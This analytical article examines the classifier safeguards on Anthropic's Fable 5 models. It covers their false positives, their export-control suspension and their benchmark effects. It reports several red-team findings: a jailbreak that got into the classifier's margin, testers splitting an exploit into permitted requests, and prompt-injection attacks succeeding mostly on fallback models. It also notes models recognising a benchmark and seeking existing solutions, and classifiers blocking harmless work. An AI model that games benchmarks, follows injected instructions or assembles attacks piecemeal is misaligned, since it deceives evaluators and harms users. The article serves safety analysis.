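The government began restoring access on 26 June, when it approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed export licences, ending the controls after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

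For most customers, the suspension was a larger loss than the false positives had been. It lasted eighteen days, or about 5% of a year. A user who worked evenly through the year would lose as many Fable 5 sessions to the suspension as to a full year in which 5% of sessions triggered a fallback, even if every fallback ruined the session. During the suspension, everyone had Opus 4.8 all of the time, which was the alternative Mowshowitz had described.

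### Why a harmless bypass led to a stricter filter

Anthropic explains that a classifier can't perfectly separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, so the company deliberately blocks some requests that it expects to be harmless. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

As a simplified example of the margin, suppose the classifier gives each request a danger score, and every dangerous request scores at least 80. If Anthropic blocks everything above 60, the margin is 20 points. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 15 points gets a harmless request through by moving it from 70 to 55, but a dangerous request that would have scored 80 still scores 65 and is blocked. A larger margin withstands stronger jailbreaks. The drawback is that harmless requests scoring between 60 and 80 are blocked even when nobody is attempting a jailbreak.

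Anthropic says the Amazon researchers got into the margin but not past it. The company still worked with the government to train a new classifier against the behaviour in the report. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers may be too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

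The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks", though Anthropic didn't say how much more often. By Anthropic's own evidence, the extra security is modest, because the classifier mainly blocks work that much weaker models can do. Its practical benefit may have been to reassure the government and so restore access to everything else the model could do. That was probably worth some extra false positives, but it means that programmers had to put up with them partly for the sake of a political settlement.

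The 99% block rate also covers only one known technique, which attackers can vary or replace. To judge the new classifier, outsiders would need to know how well it blocks new attacks and how much more often it wrongly flags ordinary code.

Anthropic blamed part of the episode on the lack of a common standard for judging jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting one based on four questions:

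- How much does the jailbreak add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first question. With an agreed scale, the government might have asked for a fix instead of ordering an immediate halt. The answers still depend on who does the testing, so the standard would be more credible if the developer didn't score jailbreaks of its own model. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, so such disputes could start before customers depend on a product.

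### Coding after the return

The published figures are only a rough guide to how much the new classifier reduced Fable 5's performance. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that the model scored about 10 points lower on the coding benchmark Apex Sway than it had in June. Scores fell most on observability tasks, which involve monitoring running software, and were more stable on integration tasks.

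A 10-point drop is surprisingly large if Opus 4.8 took over the flagged tasks. On Terminal-Bench, each interruption lowered the score by about 18 points on average, so at that rate the new classifier would have had to interrupt an additional 56% of tasks (10 / 18). If the benchmark counted blocked requests as failures and Fable 5 would have solved 80% of them, blocking an additional 12.5% of tasks would be enough (10 / 80). The same classifier could therefore lower scores much more when blocked requests count as failures than when Opus 4.8 takes over.

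The drop might also have nothing to do with the classifier. BridgeBench, which runs a benchmark of coding and hallucination, had earlier announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had got much worse, with accuracy falling from 83.3% to 68.3%. The computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30, according to Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized*. On the six tasks in both tests, the results had barely changed. A convincing comparison of Fable 5 before and after the suspension would use the same tasks, tools and fallback setting, and report how many tasks the safeguards interrupted each time.

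Even a careful rerun could overstate how much useful work the protected model does. On Senior SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark that Snorkel AI (2026) published on 7 July, Fable 5 showed signs of recognising the benchmark in 49.0% of trials, compared with 16.7% for Opus 4.8. Snorkel AI found that models that recognised it tended to look for existing solutions instead of working out their own.

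## Fable 5.1 and 5.2: narrower safeguards and what they still cost

Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a stricter cyber classifier than it had at launch. Over the next four months, Anthropic narrowed the model's safeguards in stages, although the model kept getting better at attacking software. In September, Anthropic published a second same-weights comparison, on harder tasks than the first.

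### What each announcement counts

Anthropic announced drops of 85%, 60% and 55%, but each figure counts something different:

| Change | Reported drop | What it counts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 biology update, August | About 85% | Biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products | Fable 5 at launch |
| Fable 5.1 cyber safeguards, September | About 60% | Cyber interventions per session in Claude Code | The previous safeguards on Fable 5 |
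| Fable 5.2, November | About 55% | Blocked requests in early tests on three products | Fable 5.1 |

All three figures are relative, so users can't work out from them how often they will be interrupted. The figures also include both correct and mistaken flags. A company can lower such a figure by making its classifier more accurate, permitting work it used to forbid, or letting more dangerous requests through.

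### Opus 5 and the search for vulnerabilities

Anthropic began narrowing the safeguards with Claude Opus 5, which it released between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anyone may use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but its classifiers still block the same search in compiled programs. Anthropic argues that defenders usually have the source code of what they protect, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The distinction is less useful for open-source software, because attackers can read that code too.

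Opus 5's safeguards are also less likely to trigger than those of any Fable model up to 5.1. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because that model is better at cyberattacks than Opus 5. In the test on the Firefox browser's engine, Opus 5 produced a working exploit in 52.4% of attempts, compared with 98.0% for Mythos 5.1.

Fable 5.1 adopted Opus 5's rule on source code in September. This probably added little danger, because in the same system card's test of finding flaws in open-source programs, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%. Mythos 5.1, the stronger model, is better at turning flaws into attacks, which Fable 5.1's classifiers still block. The classifiers also block penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a client's system to find its weaknesses.

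The bypass that led to the June suspension had mainly got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities. Less than three months later, the change made finding them in source code an ordinary permitted use.

### The August biology update

At launch, Fable 5's classifier blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic says that refining it first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Anthropic narrowed the classifier by rewriting its constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulting experts inside and outside the company, and retraining the classifier on new data. Fable 5 could then interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms, teach biology and help healthcare professionals with more clinical tasks. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which was now Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still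 not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

If the mix of requests stayed the same, the drop means that at least 85% of the biology fallbacks the first classifier triggered at launch were on questions Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer two months later.

In September, however, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85% as a drop in flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If this narrower claim is accurate, biology fallbacks as a whole fell by less than 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* listed the 85% among the changes that came with Fable 5.1, but Fable 5 users had had the improvement since August, so they could not expect a second drop of that size from upgrading.

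Retraining the classifier clearly helped patients and students. Anthropic verified that it "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research but gave no detection rate, so outsiders can't tell whether it now misses more of the dangerous requests.

### Better accuracy or less forbidden work?

In its launch post, Anthropic says the September change to its cyber safeguards produces 60% fewer false positives, partly because users may now search for vulnerabilities. Elsewhere in the post, it says Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different claims. The system card defines a false positive as a use that the classifier is not intended to block, and Anthropic had intended Fable 5's classifier to block vulnerability discovery. By that definition, allowing vulnerability discovery reduces interventions but not false positives.

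Let *F* be the number of earlier interventions on work that is still forbidden, *P* the number on work that is now permitted, and *E* the number of mistakes. If the new classifier makes *E*′ mistakes and still catches all forbidden work, then

drop in interventions = (*P* + *E* − *E*′) / (*F* + *P* + *E*)

Very different improvements in accuracy can produce the same 60% drop. These invented cases each start with 100 interventions and end with 40:

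| Still forbidden | Now permitted | Mistakes before | Mistakes after | Drop in mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 70 | 10 | 86% |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 75% |
| 30 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 30 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Anthropic doesn't publish the split, but one of its tests suggests that accuracy improved. Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from two older Opus models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, such as patching known flaws or responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's did. Anthropic says it did not intend to block this work in either Fable model, so most of the drop should reflect fewer mistakes.

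The baseline for the 60% reduction is also unclear. The launch post compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which may mean July's stricter ones. If so, part of the reduction would only reverse July's increase in false positives. The system card says that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at its June launch, but not how many fewer.

### Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, again as one model with two levels of safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% compared with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research.

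The overall drop of 55% reveals roughly how Fable 5.1's blocks were divided. If *x* is the cyber share and biology makes up the rest,

0.60*x* + 0.40(1 − *x*) = 0.55

so *x* is 0.75. About three-quarters of the blocks were in cybersecurity, which suggests that programmers had been bearing more of the interruptions than biologists. The figures are rounded, so the true share could be several points higher or lower.

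If the September and November figures describe similar users, Fable 5.2 interrupts cyber-related work about 16% as often as Fable 5 did at launch (0.4 × 0.4), and biology work about 9% as often (0.15 × 0.6). These reductions would lower the share of sessions interrupted from just under 5% at launch to below 1%, the first target that Zvi Mowshowitz had proposed. This is a rough estimate, since Anthropic counted sessions, interventions and blocks at different times and on different products.

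### Whether attackers gained

Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, about which it published more detail. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's coverage test, and the model was about as hard for Anthropic's automated attacker to break as Fable 5. Another outside team, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts without obtaining anything it could turn into a weapon.

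Trajectory Labs, which had also tested the June safeguards, spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws. Its testers never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in ten sessions they broke the job into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixing a flaw and writing a test for the fix. In four of those sessions, they then used a less capable model to help assemble a working exploit from the pieces.

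Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well unaided, which would make these breaks minor. This is plausible for old, well-documented flaws such as the 2021 Log4Shell vulnerability, but less so for new ones, which a less capable model might not understand. Every kind of work that a company permits also lets an attacker request another piece of an attack.

### The second same-weights comparison

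The September comparison used Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks that emphasises difficult science and engineering, including physics simulation, formal proofs, computational biology and making programs run faster on graphics processors. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with its production safeguards:

| Model | Score | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% | 660 |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 990 |
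| Opus 5 | 52.3% | 990 |
| Fable 5 | 42.0% | 990 |

The safeguards lowered the score by 5.1 points, which is 59% of Mythos 5.1's lead over Opus 5. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the loss to cyber safeguards that triggered on tasks with no cybersecurity in them. If that is right, most of the triggers were false positives. The biology classifier may also have contributed, since some tasks involved computational biology.

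Anthropic reports a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each model. If the trials are independent, the standard error of the difference between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 is

√(0.609 × 0.391 / 660 + 0.558 × 0.442 / 990) ≈ 2.5 points

The gap is about 2.1 standard errors, just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 95% interval for the loss runs from about 0.3 to 9.9 points. The safeguards probably lower the score, but the true loss could be trivial or about twice the measured gap.

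As in June, this is only a rough guide, because the trials are not really independent. Rerunning these 66 tasks would probably produce less variation than the formula assumes, but a different set of tasks could give a very different result, especially if a few tasks caused most of the interruptions.

By the same method, Fable 5.1's lead of 3.5 points over Opus 5 is only about 1.6 standard errors. Mythos 5.1 is clearly better than Opus 5 at this kind of work, but this test can't establish that Fable 5.1, the product most people can buy, is better too.

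It is more certain that there is a loss than how large it is. On the same benchmark, Mythos 5 scored about 45%, roughly 3 points above Fable 5. Fable 5 also lost 3.7 points on an older version of Terminal-Bench in June. Chance is less likely to explain all three gaps than any one of them.

Fable 5.1 lost at least as much as Fable 5, even though its safeguards interrupt less work. The two losses are too close to rank, but each interruption also lowers a stronger model's score more. Suppose safeguards interrupt 20% of tasks and lower the score on each by 15 points, for an average loss of 3 points. If a better classifier cuts interruptions to 8% of tasks, but a stronger model loses 40 points on each, the average loss is 3.2 points. As its models improve, a company therefore has to keep improving its classifiers to keep the loss from growing.

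Anthropic doesn't report how many Terminal-Bench trials the safeguards interrupted. An interruption can lower one trial's score by at most 100 points, so if the whole 5.1-point gap is real, the safeguards interrupted at least 5% of trials. If Mythos 5.1 would have solved the interrupted trials at its average rate of 60.9%, the minimum rises to 8% (5.1 / 60.9).

September's table gives separate scores for the two versions only on this benchmark, whereas June's did so on four. It therefore has no new data on the routine programming where Fable 5 had lost half a point or less. A drop in score from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 can't replace that comparison, because it may have other causes. Fable 5.1 scored slightly below Fable 5 on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark that requires changes to stay within the task, but Anthropic traced this to small unrequested edits, such as a comment in a neighbouring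 file, and not to its safeguards.

### Short interruptions in long tasks

On Toolathlon, the test of office and data tasks, the safeguards redirected 11 of Fable 5.1's 324 trials to Opus 4.8 and ended another four, which counted as failures. They therefore intervened in 4.6% of trials, although the work mostly has nothing to do with weapons or hacking. The four failures lowered the score by at most 1.2 points.

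In June, Fable 5's classifiers blocked ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding programs, altogether. Anthropic now reports 87.6% for Fable 5.1, compared with 85.4% for Opus 5. In a version of the test with several agents working together, a fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of episodes but under 1% of all turns. Both figures are accurate, but the safeguards look almost unavoidable on such projects when counted by episode and negligible when counted by turn.

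The second number is the better measure of lost performance in this test, because the model evidently continued after each interruption. The same flags could reduce performance more in the apps, where a conversation stays on the fallback model until the user switches back.

### When an interruption scores zero

On OSWorld 2.0, a test of long tasks on a desktop computer, Anthropic gave Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 a zero on every task in which the safeguards intervened. It did the same for Fable 5 on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. On the other benchmarks in its launch table, a fallback model finished the interrupted tasks. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that the software running the first two tests couldn't hand an unfinished task to another model.

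Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 by only 2.5 points (77.9% to 75.4%, with partial credit). A few interruptions could have made its lead look considerably smaller, because a zero lowers the average much more than a fallback answer does. If Fable 5.1 would otherwise have scored 80% on the interrupted tasks, zeros on 3% of all tasks would have lowered its score by 2.4 points.

Scoring interrupted tasks as zero makes the improvement between versions on AutomationBench look larger than it was. Fable 5 scored 17.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, but only Fable 5 received zeros for interruptions. If the interrupted tasks were as hard as the rest, the safeguards would have had to stop 46% of all tasks to account for the whole difference (1 − 17.1 / 31.4). That is implausible for sales and accounting work, so most of the gain is probably real.

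Neither rule is wrong, since some users have fallback and others don't. Readers go astray only when they compare scores produced under different rules.

### What biologists lose with Opus 5

Since a flagged biology request now goes to Opus 5, the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 indicates how much worse the answer may be. Anthropic tested both on ten sets of life-science problems:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 | Difference, in points |
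|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in laboratory protocols | 70.2% | 61.1% | +9.1 |
| Analysing gene activity across a tissue sample | 77.6% | 72.5% | +5.1 |
| Designing new protein sequences | 46.0% | 42.4% | +3.6 |
| Organic chemistry | 69.2% | 65.7% | +3.5 |
| Predicting the effects of mutations | 49.3% | 47.7% | +1.6 |
| Ranking protein designs | 49.3% | 48.0% | +1.3 |
| Analysing single-cell data | 61.9% | 60.6% | +1.3 |
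| Data problems that human experts solved | 90.3% | 91.4% | −1.1 |
| Extending laboratory protocols | 77.2% | 80.0% | −2.8 |
| Data problems that human experts could not solve | 44.1% | 51.8% | −7.7 |

The average difference is 1.4 points. For much data analysis, a biologist may lose little when Opus 5 takes over, and may sometimes get a better answer. The loss is larger for laboratory troubleshooting. In June, when the fallback was Opus 4.8, the difference was about 6 points on the hardest data problems. Upgrading the fallback model may therefore have helped scientists as much as some improvements to the classifier.

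But if Opus 5 is nearly as good at biology as Fable 5, sending dangerous requests to it does little to reduce the danger. Anthropic says that Opus 5 is less capable at biology and can't help a malicious user as much. The benchmarks support this only modestly, but they may miss the abilities that worry Anthropic most, such as protein design. When Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to bind to 12 targets, nearly half of its designs worked in the laboratory, compared with a typical 10–15%. Anthropic still judges the model to be below the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, "with some uncertainty", so its biology safeguards remain a precaution.

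### Refusals by the model and its instructions

Anthropic's security users lose help mainly because of the classifiers. In a Claude Code test without them, Mythos 5.1 assisted with 98.4% of sensitive but permitted requests, such as scanning a network or checking a website for flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused nearly all requests in a test of advanced security work, so removing its outer safeguards hardly helped. The two tests used different requests, but the results suggest that verified access to an unmodified model may help users more at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

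Anthropic also measured a cheaper safeguard, the standing instructions that it gives the model in its chat app. These tests covered 16 policy areas and left the classifiers off:

| Fable 5.1 | Harmless response to harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Without the app's instructions | 94.67% | 0% |
| With the app's instructions | 99.53% | 0.34% |

The instructions removed about nine-tenths of the harmful responses but also led the model to refuse roughly one harmless request in 300. They do not protect the API, where developers write their own instructions. They would also do little against a skilled attacker with a jailbreak, which is the danger the classifiers address.

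### A fallback model that is easier to trick

Safeguards against misuse can also make users more vulnerable to attacks by other people. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a web page, email or file. An agent that reads the instruction during a task may follow it, for example by forwarding the user's private messages. Older models often resist these attacks less well, so a false positive that moves a task to an older model can put the user at greater risk.

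The AI security company Gray Swan tested this in coding environments with an automated attacker. The cyber classifier sent almost all of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8, where about one attack in ten succeeded. No attack succeeded on the few hundred requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A stronger attacker succeeded in more than half of its attempts overall, again only against Opus 4.8, which handled nearly two-thirds of the requests. The less capable Claude Sonnet 5 resisted both attackers better than Fable 5.1 did with its safeguards on.

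These tests probably exaggerate the difference between the models. Gray Swan trained its attacker against earlier Claude models, so its methods suited Opus 4.8. The classifier may also have flagged the requests with the most forceful attacks. Still, users received answers from the whole system, including the fallback model, and that system was easier to attack than Fable 5.1 alone.

paddo writes that every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests ran on the fallback model. That is true of the coding tests but not of all the others. On a broader benchmark of known attacks, fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded, and the rate was about the same with and without fallback. In web browsing, about a sixth of attempts involved fallback, and these accounted for nearly three-quarters of the successful attacks.

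Probes that look for injected instructions cut successful coding attacks by more than three-quarters, and no browsing attack succeeded with Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards on. A developer whose agent lacks such protections could have flagged requests blocked rather than sent to a weaker model. The agent would then fail more often, but the weaker model would not be exposed to hostile web pages.

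### Why Fable 5.1 measured as slightly less aligned

Fallback also affects how the product responds to harmful requests. Anthropic runs an automated audit in which AI investigators try to provoke bad behaviour, such as helping with fraud or deceiving a user. Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks scored slightly lower on alignment than Mythos 5.1, although the two have the same weights.

Anthropic explains that the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. In the audit, a classifier could stop Mythos 5.1 but could not pass its conversation to another model. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 may be more willing to help with a harmful request but less capable of doing it well, and at such low scores the audit mostly measures willingness, so the result is weak evidence that fallback increases real harm. But it shows that developers should safety-test the whole product, because testing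 the main model alone would have missed the effect.

Mythos 5.1 did worse on one measure, help with forbidden cyberattacks, because it ran without the cyber classifiers.

### Privacy and customer complaints

The September release also addressed the 30-day data retention that had kept some organisations from using Fable 5. Anthropic announced a system that stores the data on cloud infrastructure the customer controls. By default, the customer's staff carry out any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers may use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had declined to test Fable 5, has verified scores for Fable 5.1.

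Anthropic had commercial reasons to make these changes. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Competition can usefully push a company to fix false positives, but it creates just as much pressure to remove justified interventions. Detection rates should therefore get as much publicity as falling numbers of blocks.

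### Who can get fewer restrictions

Anthropic runs two verification programmes for people whose legitimate work triggers the safeguards. The Cyber Verification Program is for defensive security work. When Fable 5.1 launched, this programme offered certain Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos soon. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals a version of Mythos with safeguards suited to research and development, and all other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed the life sciences programme with the US government and had enrolled only its first participants by September.

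At that point, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. By November Anthropic had expanded both programmes, and in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) it invited organisations working on beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos.

Access to Mythos can help defenders substantially. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in a test, about 150 more than Opus 5.5, a newer Opus model, which rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards off. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in its searches for vulnerabilities.

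Companies can get part of this benefit without joining a programme. Claude Security, a product for Anthropic's enterprise customers, uses Mythos to scan code for flaws and suggest fixes that a person reviews. Customers can't ask the model for an exploit. This is a promising way to limit misuse, because Anthropic controls the task and doesn't have to infer the user's purpose from each request.

It doesn't help people whose work falls outside that task. A student of virology, an unaffiliated drug researcher or a programmer checking an old program whose source code has been lost would still be subject to the public safeguards. Some may qualify for verification, but many have no employer to vouch for them and no security or research job to verify.
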